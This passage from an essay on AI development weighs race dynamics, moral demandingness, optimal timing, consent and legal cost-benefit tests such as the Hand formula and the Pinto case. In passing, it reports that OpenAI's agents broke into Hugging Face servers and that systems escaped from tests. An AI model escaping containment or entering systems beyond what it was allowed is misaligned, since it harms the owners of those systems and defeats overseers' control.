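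The strictness of the tenfold margin depends on which harms the developer counts. If it counts only the risk that its entry adds to the race, it may add up to 0.45 percentage points for the 4.5 it removes. But someone who agrees with Williams about responsibility might count everything the developer's own system would do. The developer would then impose 4.5 points of risk (30% of 15%) to prevent nine points of risk from its rival (30% of 30%), so the benefit would be only twice the harm. To reach a tenfold margin, its own figure would have to fall from 15% to 3%. Saunders also writes that a one-in-a-thousand chance of igniting the atmosphere would probably have been too high for the first atomic test, and 15% is 150 times that.

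The standard of 95% confidence is easier to defend, but the developer in the example would also struggle to meet it. It would have to be almost sure that its entry adds less than 4.5 points of risk, and nobody knows how to measure that.

Saunders's model for an exit is the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Hitler would get one first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left. Most of his colleagues stayed, although their original reason for building the bomb had lapsed. In a 1985 account, he recalled that some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

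Rotblat's condition was unusually clear because there was one enemy and it had stopped trying. An AI developer can nearly always find another rival to worry about. If it would keep racing as long as anyone less careful was still in the field, it has no exit strategy. Saunders suggests stopping when the developer's lead is big enough to make more speed unnecessary, or when a change in the developer or its rivals makes its own victory less valuable. To stop, the developer could turn from making more capable models to selling products and making its existing models more reliable. It needn't close the company, which Saunders considers unrealistic.

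He also warns developers not to "race your own shadow", which means hurrying because they assume, without checking, that the race is close. A follower that has been copying the leader may be only weeks behind and still be unable to overtake it. At OpenAI, Saunders saw no serious effort to follow his principles on racing, apart from one failed attempt at an alternative, and he eventually resigned.

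### Whether the race is worth winning

The arguments so far assume that winning is better than losing. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, questioned this in Time in 2023. She argued that one side can always get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case developers lose by rushing. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint anyway and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob.

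Whether Grace is right depends on facts that the comparison leaves open. She lists several, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how much one party's precautions protect everyone else, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She adds that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, although it matters a great deal to the companies' investors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the case in more detail. They write mainly about states, and more about self-interest than morality, but they think the same arguments undermine a moral case for racing. They start from their opponents' assumptions, which are that AGI is feasible soon, that it will let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters enormously who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. On those assumptions, each side does better by racing, whatever the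 other does. They then lower two of the payoffs, first because disasters are more likely when both sides race, and then because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anybody. The table gives one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Original case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
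| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, racing does no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it still does better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races, so it never does worse. However, if both sides are holding back, neither now has a reason to start racing.

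Holding back would be the right response to a racing rival only if a shared race were worse than defeat. Grace's point about the AI winning suggests that it could be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, but they leave that out of their payoffs. They also take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to do so.

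That reply works better for two governments than for half a dozen companies, because a company that slows down may reassure its competitors but also loses customers to them. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a race to AGI is under way, they mean a race between nations. They observed in 2025 that governments had invested little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, repeat the point and find that China, at least in public, doesn't seem to be trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Two of the three authors are the same, so this isn't independent confirmation. If they are right, though, American developers that cite China as the worse winner are relying on a race that isn't yet under way and that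 their own conduct could help to start.

The other side's strongest argument is that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A company could make the same argument. The developer with the two-month repair faces a hard choice only because its rival is seven weeks behind. With a ten-week lead, it could have finished the repair and still been first. Safety researchers may also need the most capable systems, to study and to use as assistants. And a leading developer may influence how its rivals behave. If its methods and example lowered the careless rival's figure from 30% to 27%, the gain from entering would rise from 4.5 points to 6.6.

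A lead helps only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligent systems would do what people intend. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States pulled ahead. Developers raise a similar doubt when their executives answer requests for better monitoring by citing the release date, as the New York Times found at OpenAI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they know less about safety at every stage. Finding out that a system is dangerous is also of little use to a developer that can't stop without losing the race.

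A developer might be able to influence its rivals without racing them. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control. A laboratory that stayed out of the race and gave away safety methods that lowered the careless rival's figure from 30% to 25% would do more good than the careful developer does by entering. It is unclear whether an outsider without access to the newest models could achieve that.

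### How far a developer can trust its own carefulness

Every developer that uses the lesser-evil argument has to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but if three competing developers all believe this, at least two of them are wrong.

People are poor judges of whether they are safer than others. When the psychologist Ola Svenson (1981) asked drivers to compare themselves with the rest of their group, 88% of the Americans rated themselves safer than the median. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with both sides reading the same evidence. When the negotiators knew which side they were on before reading it, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Having a side apparently changed how they read the evidence. AI executives already have a side when they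 read the evidence about their own company's safety, and they have far more money at stake than the volunteers did.

Even a moderate bias would matter in the worked example. Suppose the careful developer has underestimated its own risk by five points and overestimated its rival's by five. The true figures are then 20% and 25%, and the gain from entering is 1.5 points instead of 4.5. A small increase in the speed of the race could cancel that gain.

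Companies seem to stretch the argument to suit their interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material because they would hurt America's chances against China. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the idea that democracies should scale up AI quickly to stay ahead, raises the possibility that a wish to avoid regulation is behind that idea, and notes that tobacco and oil companies also found inventive arguments against regulation. A selfish motive is a reason to want the figures from someone other than the companies, though it doesn't make the argument false.

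Glover's discussion raised a similar worry about the claim that one person's act makes no difference. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the worry is that people would use specious versions of the claim to rationalise terrible behaviour, so perhaps only a few people should know when it is sound. It is too late to keep the lesser-evil argument from AI companies, but outsiders can still check whether a particular company is entitled to use it.

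Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any high-risk decision, because he doubts that those who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. He also ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof comes first, though he thinks it is out of reach for AI. Arguments that no independent critic has examined come second to last, just above general impressions. A developer's private conviction that it is more careful than its rivals belongs near the bottom of that list.

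The incidents known so far don't show which developer is more careful, since some companies may look harder for them than others. A developer could at least state in advance what evidence would persuade it that a rival was more careful. If it can't think of any, it has no good reason to put its own figure at 15% and its rival's at 30%.

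## How much a developer can be asked to give up

Even a developer that has estimated honestly how careful it is has to decide how much to spend on being careful. Suppose the two-month repair would cost it $200 million, mostly in lost sales, and would spare strangers $600 million of damage from break-ins. People who agree on those figures can still disagree about whether the developer is morally obliged to make the repair, because moral theories differ on how large a sacrifice anyone owes.

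Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, sets the most demanding standard. He argues that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. His milder version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Either version requires someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer was writing about refugees in Bengal, and he thought that neither their distance nor the number of other people who could help them made any difference to our duty. His stronger version probably requires the developer to pay for the repair. The milder one is harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether a loss of $200 million to a large company is morally significant.

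Most people think we may care more about our own lives than Singer allows. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, up to some multiple that he didn't specify. If the multiple is five, a person may decline to do what is best overall unless the net benefit is more than five times his own loss. The repair has a net benefit of $400 million, and five times its cost is $1 billion, so a developer with this permission could ship on schedule. It would have to make the repair only if the damage exceeded $1.2 billion.

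Shelly Kagan (1984) objected that the permission allows too much. If a man may keep $10,000 rather than spend it on saving a stranger's life, he may apparently also kill his uncle to inherit $10,000, because he gains as much and one person dies either way. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Scheffler later discussed a narrower permission that covers failing to help but not doing harm. Under this version, a person may have to give up far more to avoid harming others than to help them.

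Selling a system that criminals can misuse falls between doing harm and allowing it, since the criminals choose to break in but the developer supplies the tool. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to doing harm, because OpenAI's agents entered the servers without a criminal directing them.

### Whether a company has a life to protect

Scheffler defended the permission to give one's own projects extra weight by pointing out that people naturally care about those projects out of proportion to how much they matter to the world. This probably doesn't apply to a company. If a developer closes, nobody dies, and most of its engineers will soon find other work. Any extra weight given to the company's interests has to come from the people who depend on it.

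Investors, who bought shares knowing that they might lose money, would bear much of the $200 million loss. Some also own shares in the rival and would lose little if customers moved to it. Staff can have a better claim, though a cleaner who loses his job has a stronger complaint than an engineer whose shares are worth less. The same $200 million can therefore matter more or less depending on who bears it. A developer that cites its employees as a reason to hurry should be able to show that the loss would reach them.

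Executives also have duties to investors that they don't have to strangers, but the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster (1991) argued that these don't give a company more freedom than its owners have as individuals. He borrowed the legal maxim that nobody can give what he doesn't have, and concluded that investors can't expect managers to do on their behalf what would be wrong by the community's reasonable standards. If it would be wrong for a sole owner to ship the faulty system to save $200 million, it would also be wrong for a manager to do it on behalf of ten thousand owners.

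A developer founded to make AI safer might say that its survival serves everyone. That may be true, but it is a claim about results, so the developer has to support it with the sort of estimates that the lesser-evil argument requires. It can't also give its survival several times the normal weight as a personal project. Companies probably deserve some leeway for the sake of the people who work in them, but a multiple of five is hard to defend when most of the loss is lower returns on shares.

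### Two months or eight

The repair concerns the developer's own system, but other tasks are the responsibility of the whole industry. Suppose four developers have models that can find flaws in widely used software, and somebody needs to patch the worst flaws before criminals get similar models. The work would take one developer's security engineers eight months, or two months if all four developers shared it equally. If three refuse, does the fourth owe two months of work or eight?

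Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, supports the lower figure. He argues that principles like Singer's are unfair because, under them, people who comply must do more when others don't. For Murphy, helping others is a shared task, and each of us has to do only what would fall to us if everyone did their part. He doesn't object to morality being demanding, so he could have accepted eight months from each developer if the task had been four times as large.

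Murphy's limit might even reduce what the willing developer must do to less than two months of work. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory* that, on fair-share views, other people's failures can change what someone has to do but can't raise her costs above her fair share. If all four developers divert their engineers, none falls behind, and a month might cost each $100 million in postponed sales. A developer that does the work alone also loses customers, so a month might cost it $250 million. Its fair share is still $200 million, which pays for only 24 days. It could then cite its rivals' refusal as a reason to do less than if they had helped.

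In 1972 Singer considered a similar argument, that I needn't give more than £5 to the refugees because they would have enough if everyone in circumstances like mine gave that much. He answered that this conclusion holds only if everyone does give £5, and since they won't, giving more will prevent more suffering. *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) uses Murphy's own reasoning to argue against him. If it is unfair for us to suffer because of others' failings, it is also unfair for those who need help, and they will suffer much more.

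Murphy's view is least convincing when helping is easy. If two passers-by come upon two drowning children and one walks away, Murphy holds that the other may stop after saving one child. The philosopher Keith Horton (not Joe Horton, who wrote about the collapsing building) finds this very hard to believe. In *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011), he argues that the unfairness of having to do more than one's share grows with the extra sacrifice. That unfairness is almost no reason to refuse to save the second child, but it could be decisive when the extra sacrifice is very large, even if others would benefit greatly. For the willing developer, the answer then depends on how much the other six months would cost and how much damage the patches would prevent. It need not wait the full eight months if that would bankrupt it, but it must wait longer than two if another month would block most of the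 attacks.

The fair share also depends on when one counts the people who should contribute. Kugelberg and Stemplowska imagine adults reaching the pond one after another, and argue that any moment for dividing up the rescue would be arbitrary. The same is true of AI. Eight months divided among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is nearly three months each, but only a little over one month each if Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also count.

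David Miller's chapter *Taking up the slack?* sets out the problem in general terms. Miller objects that the people who shirk remain responsible for what they left undone. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we don't usually refuse to help the victims of wrongdoing just because the wrongdoer is responsible. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts both points. He thinks those who comply must take up at least some of the slack, and that those who shirk wrong both the people they fail to help and whoever has to do their work.

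Each of the three rivals might deny the second wrong by saying that even if it had helped, the willing developer would still have lost customers to the other two. Finley describes a similar case in which two swimmers refuse to help a third save six drowning children, and each points out that the third would have had to save just as many if only one of them had helped. He answers with Alvin Goldman's account of voting, on which everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decided it. So each rival has contributed to the willing developer's burden and might owe it compensation, perhaps part of the cost of the patches.

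The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that people will shirk more if they know that somebody conscientious will step in. Among AI companies, this is the free-rider problem that Juvshik described. But this worry is mainly a reason for governments to make everyone contribute. It does little to help the people whose software stays open to attack in the meantime. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* reaches a related conclusion about countries that fail to cut their emissions. It grants that making up the difference is unfair to other countries, but argues that the unfairness isn't decisive.

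Defenders of slack-taking still have to say where the duty ends. Finley leaves the amount open, and *The limits of nonideal duties* cites this omission as a reason to keep a role for fair shares. Developers could also do too much. If each of the four developers expected the others to refuse, and each secretly did the whole job, they would spend 32 months on eight months of work. Singer noticed that charity has this problem only when people give at about the same time without knowing what others are doing. A developer can avoid it by announcing which flaws it is working on.

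Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, so it doesn't reduce what a developer must do about the dangers of its own system. He argues that we share duties to help, but that each of us has a separate duty not to harm. If three developers test their models on poorly isolated machines, the first two developers' failures don't reduce the third's duty to contain its own model.

### Safety or position

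One developer can take over the others' share of patching, and eight months of that work would protect people whatever the others did with their models, but eight months of waiting might not. Suppose the four developers should each hold back a new model for two months so that hospitals and banks can prepare for it, and three refuse. If the fourth holds its model back for all eight months, the hospitals and banks get no extra time, because the other three models are already on sale. Even if all four waited, the hospitals and banks would get two months, not eight, because the waits would overlap.

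A sacrifice is easiest to require when it would prevent harm even if every rival carried on as before. The two-month repair meets this condition because it removes a fault from the developer's own system. It might do less good than the $600 million figure suggests, because if the rival's system has the same fault, some of the criminals will use that system instead. Parfit's example of the two gunmen suggests that the developer would still be wrong to supply the tool, but an estimate of the repair's benefit has to subtract the harm those criminals would do with the rival's system.

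When a developer loses its position in the race, part of its loss may be a rival's gain. Suppose the developer loses $200 million, of which $150 million is profit that goes to the rival instead. The world has then lost only $50 million. Someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight should therefore put the cost of the repair lower than the developer does, unless the rival would use its new position badly. For the same reason, losing customers does no good in itself. A developer makes nobody safer by falling behind if it repairs nothing, learns nothing and doesn't change how its rivals behave.

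This gives a developer reason to look for precautions that protect many people without setting it back much in the race, such as switching off the dangerous ability until the repair is finished.

### What delay costs everyone else

The public can also lose from a delay, and some people, including Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, think it loses so much that developers should hurry. A common argument for delay is that extinction would destroy the whole future of civilisation, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a long wait. Barnett replies that AI systems that replaced us, unlike an asteroid that wiped us out, could carry civilisation on. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, would then have no obvious reason to prefer a human future. Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the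 time. But those people also stand to gain if AI cures diseases and slows ageing, and he thinks speed is better for them if the risk of extinction is fairly low, say below 15%.

The claim about replacement is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody knows whether the AI systems that replaced us would be conscious, or what they would want. Barnett replies that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since their civilisation could also turn out better than ours. But we know that human lives can be worth living, and not knowing what would replace them seems a poor reason to risk them. Also, many people who want their grandchildren to live aren't utilitarians.

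In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its arrival, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

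That figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The answer changes if safety research reduces the risk over time. Bostrom's basic timing model gives the best date for launching it as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose the risk starts at 15%, the careful developer's figure in the earlier example, and research halves it every year, so that *r* is about 0.69. Under the formula, the developer should wait a little over two years, until the risk falls to about 3.4%. Waiting makes sense at first because research removes 7.5 percentage points of risk in the first year, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. If the risk started at 1%, the developer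 should launch at once.

So on some ordinary assumptions, the model supports a delay much longer than two months. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers can learn most when they have the real system to study. The developer in the example has a finished system with a known fault. Although that system is not superintelligent, the same reasoning supports repairing it before release.

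The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures mainly people's well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, but that people would quote it in favour of speed. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this as the way to judge the matter overall, and that it helps to study one part of a complicated question at a time.

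Another problem with the 97% figure is that, as Bostrom notes, the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live longer. His later models account for people's dislike of risk, which generally makes the best delay longer. He also discusses giving priority to the worst off, which probably makes it shorter because the old and the sick can't wait as long.

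### How long one developer can keep the public waiting

Barnett and Bostrom are mostly concerned with how fast the world as a whole develops AI. A single company's delay matters much less to the public if a rival is close behind, because the public waits only for the length of the delay or the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If the rival is seven weeks behind, a three-week delay postpones the benefits by three weeks, but a delay of two months or even a year postpones them by only about seven weeks, since the rival then offers a similar system. Bostrom makes a related point when he writes that a frontrunner's pause "expires once a competitor catches up".

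If the new system could prevent all 170,000 daily deaths, a seven-week delay would allow about 8.3 million preventable deaths. No system now on sale comes close to that. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through long clinical trials. A short delay mostly deprives the public of a few weeks of better software, though this can matter a good deal to a hospital that needs to find flaws in its own network.

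The seven-week limit assumes that the rival can finish without copying the developer's product; otherwise, the public will wait longer. It also assumes that the rival's system will do roughly the same things and be available to the same people. The limit applies to one generation of systems at a time. If the developer would otherwise have extended its lead to twenty weeks by the next generation, stopping altogether could eventually delay the public's access by twenty weeks. If the rival slows down too, the public waits longer, but everyone has more time to prepare.

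The limit reduces the benefits of waiting as well as the costs. If any system at this level would be dangerous, the developer's delay postpones the danger by seven weeks at most. After that, the developer protects people only through what it has done with the time, such as finishing the repair or helping others defend themselves. So a year's delay doesn't keep a dangerous ability out of the world, or a cure from patients, for a whole year.

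### Consent

These calculations leave out whether the people at risk have agreed to the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge, which would save his passengers five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a system that might kill everyone has asked almost none of the people whose lives he is risking.

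Some risk is unavoidable, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI in return for its benefits, which include protection from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. At the pace of late 2026, when four developers released twelve models in six weeks, that would take about four months. The actual risk from each release is presumably far smaller, but a developer that accepts the risk from its own model adds to the risks other companies have accepted in the same way.

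Medicine requires each patient's informed consent. Häggström doesn't think this works for AI, because giving everyone on Earth a veto would prohibit nearly any large project. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This would still expose a minority to a risk they had voted against, as many laws do. The requirement would be excessive for an ordinary software release, but it seems more reasonable for a system that its own makers think could end civilisation.

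Polls are a poor substitute for this kind of consent, but they give some idea of what people want. Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, and 80% wanted to keep government rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In an Axios Harris poll published that May, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if this delayed breakthroughs.

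Neither question mentioned a rival. People who are happy for the whole industry to slow down might not want an American company to wait while a Chinese one goes ahead. They might also reconsider if a sick relative were hoping for a treatment. And Americans can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere whom these systems might harm. Still, most of the people polled said they would rather wait, so a developer can't easily claim to be hurrying on the public's behalf.

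## How law and engineering decide when a precaution costs too much

Courts and safety regulators have worked out tests for how much a company must spend to protect strangers. Judges developed the main ones in cases about barges and coal mines. An AI developer could apply the same tests to a delayed release without first deciding how large a sacrifice morality can demand.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the moorings of the barge *Anna C* gave way in New York harbour. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the man in charge had gone ashore the evening before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended.

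Learned Hand, the American appeal judge who wrote the opinion, made the answer depend on three things: the probability (P) that the barge would break loose, the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

For example, if keeping a man aboard costs $50 and removes a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, the owner must do it, because it prevents an expected loss of $100. If the precaution only reduces the chance of an accident, P is the size of the reduction.

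Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, with barges constantly moving, somebody was likely to be careless with the lines. But he required an attendant only during daylight working hours, since the barge must not be "the bargee's prison". The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

### When the whole industry is careless

A company may object that nobody else in its industry takes the precaution either. Hand had ruled on that defence fifteen years earlier, in a case about two tugs. In March 1928 the *T. J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a radio forecast, and a later forecast was for worse weather. Neither the *Hooper* nor the other tug had a working receiver. Only one shipping line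 supplied its tugs with radios, and the rest left it to their crews.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The remark went further than the case needed, because some tugs carried radios and the industry had no settled custom, but courts still rely on it. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, an entry on a case-law website, lists 381 citations, 67 of them from the last 25 years.

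Under this rule, OpenAI couldn't clear itself of carelessness over the Hugging Face break-in merely by showing that its rivals' systems had also escaped from tests. The ruling also gives a careful developer some influence over its rivals, because once it monitors all its test runs and explains how, they will find it harder to argue in court that monitoring is impractical.

### Gross disproportion

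British law requires more precaution than the Hand formula does. The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that a miner, Mr Edwards, was killed when an underground roadway collapsed on him. The Coal Board said that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, but his widow sued and won.

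Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", that a safety measure requires. The owner may leave out the measure only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a sacrifice slightly greater than the benefit is no excuse. In an American negligence case, by contrast, the injured person normally has to prove that the precaution was worth taking.

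Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the test as a bias on the side of safety. HSE has no fixed formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under these rules, a company must spend up to three times the expected benefit to protect workers, up to twice the benefit when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times when it is high. These ratios are HSE's working practice and have no authority from the courts. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that Edwards was a personal injury claim and is older than the law HSE now uses it to interpret.

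### A $500 million delay

Suppose delaying a release would cost a developer $500 million and remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The delay would prevent $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million, in expected damage. The tests differ on whether the developer must delay in this case.

| Test | Most the developer must spend | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | $100 million | No |
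| Disproportion factor of two | $200 million | No |
| Disproportion factor of three | $300 million | No |
| Disproportion factor of ten | $1 billion | Yes |

A possible trillion-dollar disaster seems a good candidate for the factor of ten. HSE thinks the ratio should rise with the risk, and that one accident that kills ten people is worse than ten accidents that kill one each. But a developer could argue for a factor of two because 1 in 10,000 is a small probability. HSE leaves such questions to judgement, so the British test is stricter than Hand's but no more precise.

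The answer also depends heavily on the probability, and two engineers can easily differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates for a system nobody has used yet. The Hand formula requires the delay if it removes a risk of more than 1 in 2,000, and the factor of ten lowers that threshold to 1 in 20,000. Under either test, a developer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 has to wait, while one who puts it at 1 in 100,000 can release on schedule.

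A developer might also dispute what belongs in the $500 million. HSE counts money spent on the measure, the cost of a temporary shutdown, and lost productivity that results directly from it, minus any savings the measure brings. Its guidance doesn't mention customers who go to a rival during the shutdown. HSE also won't consider whether a particular company can afford the measure, because it wants to give companies "a level playing field". ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise holds every operator to one standard whatever its size or resources. A small developer therefore couldn't argue that having less money than Google makes containment unreasonable for it.

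### When the harm is extinction or nobody knows the odds

Both tests require a figure for the harm. American regulators value a life by the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recommended that figure to companies, and the Department of Transportation was using it at the time. At $9.1 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to about $73,000 trillion. The Hand formula would then require a delay costing $500 million even if it lowered the risk of extinction by as little as 1 in 146 million.

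Almost any precaution passes that test, even after the developer has taken others. If a measure reduced extinction risk by one percentage point, the formula would justify spending up to $728 trillion on it, several times what the world produces in a year. But the value of a life used here comes from small differences in pay and was never meant for this purpose. The $910 a worker accepts for a tiny risk to himself doesn't measure how bad he would consider the death of everyone he knows, and the calculation also leaves out people who would have been born later.

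Courts also use the Hand formula to decide who pays after harm has occurred, and it encourages care because a careless company expects to lose a lawsuit. But after an extinction there would be no one to sue and no court, and even after a trillion-dollar disaster a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer that weighed the cost of waiting only against the damages it expected to pay would therefore take too little care.

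When the probability is unknown, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If nobody can estimate the risk within a factor of a hundred, the developer will usually win when the victim must show that the delay was worth $500 million, and usually lose when it must itself show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Edwards rule, which puts the burden on the developer, seems fairer here because the developer created the system and knows the most about it. But a company that has to disprove every speculative danger might never release anything.

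British nuclear power gives some grounds for that worry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) attributes high costs and delays partly to risk aversion in a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. It also criticises people for excusing poor outcomes by showing how well they followed procedures. An AI developer could likewise write thousands of pages of risk assessments and still leave a test machine connected to the internet.

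HSE has a more practical way to deal with uncertainty. It expects companies to start from established good practice and doesn't let them use a cost-benefit calculation to undermine it. When they do calculate, it wants them to check whether changing the doubtful assumptions changes the result. A developer could treat testing and containment as good practice and calculate costs and benefits only for unusual measures, such as a long delay. Like Hand, HSE warns that an industry's common practice may not be good practice. This approach at least avoids putting a price on extinction, but it doesn't settle how long a delay should be when no good practice exists yet.

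### The Ford Pinto

The best-known case of a company weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefits is the Ford Pinto, a small car that Ford rushed out to compete with imports. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of leaving a dangerous fuel tank unchanged for eight years because its calculations showed that improvements wouldn't pay. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) published the figures from a Ford memo. A change to 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, would have cost $137 million. It would have prevented 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, a benefit Ford valued at $49.5 million.

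Ford valued each death at $200,000. Viscusi traces this figure to court awards to bereaved families, mainly for lost income, and calls it far too low as a price for preventing a death. At any value above about $690,000, the benefits of the safety change would have exceeded its costs. Even at $200,000, the change cost only 2.8 times its benefit, so a British regulator requiring precautions that cost up to three times their benefit would have required it.

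However, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that the memo was about fires when cars roll over, not the rear-end collisions involved in the Pinto's defect. Ford wrote it in response to a proposed federal safety rule, and the lawyers who sued Ford used it to portray the company as callous. The memo doesn't support the claim that Ford decided to let Pinto drivers burn to save $11.

Schwartz also corrected the death toll. According to WardsAuto's *My Somewhat Begrudging Apology To Ford Pinto*, he counted 27 deaths from rear-end fires, not the thousands that many people imagined. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) draws on his work to show that the Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for small cars in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Its rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars, but the numbers are small and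 Schwartz was cautious about them.

Much of the case against Ford holds even after these corrections. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), the court upheld damages for a 13-year-old boy who was badly burned in a Pinto fire. Because Ford was appealing against the jury's verdict, the court had to read the evidence in the boy's favour. On that reading, Ford rushed the Pinto's development and positioned the fuel tank to suit the car's styling. The fuel system failed crash tests at 21 miles per hour, and the results reached the managers who approved production. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision like the boy's. A former Ford executive testified that the managers went ahead with production to save money.

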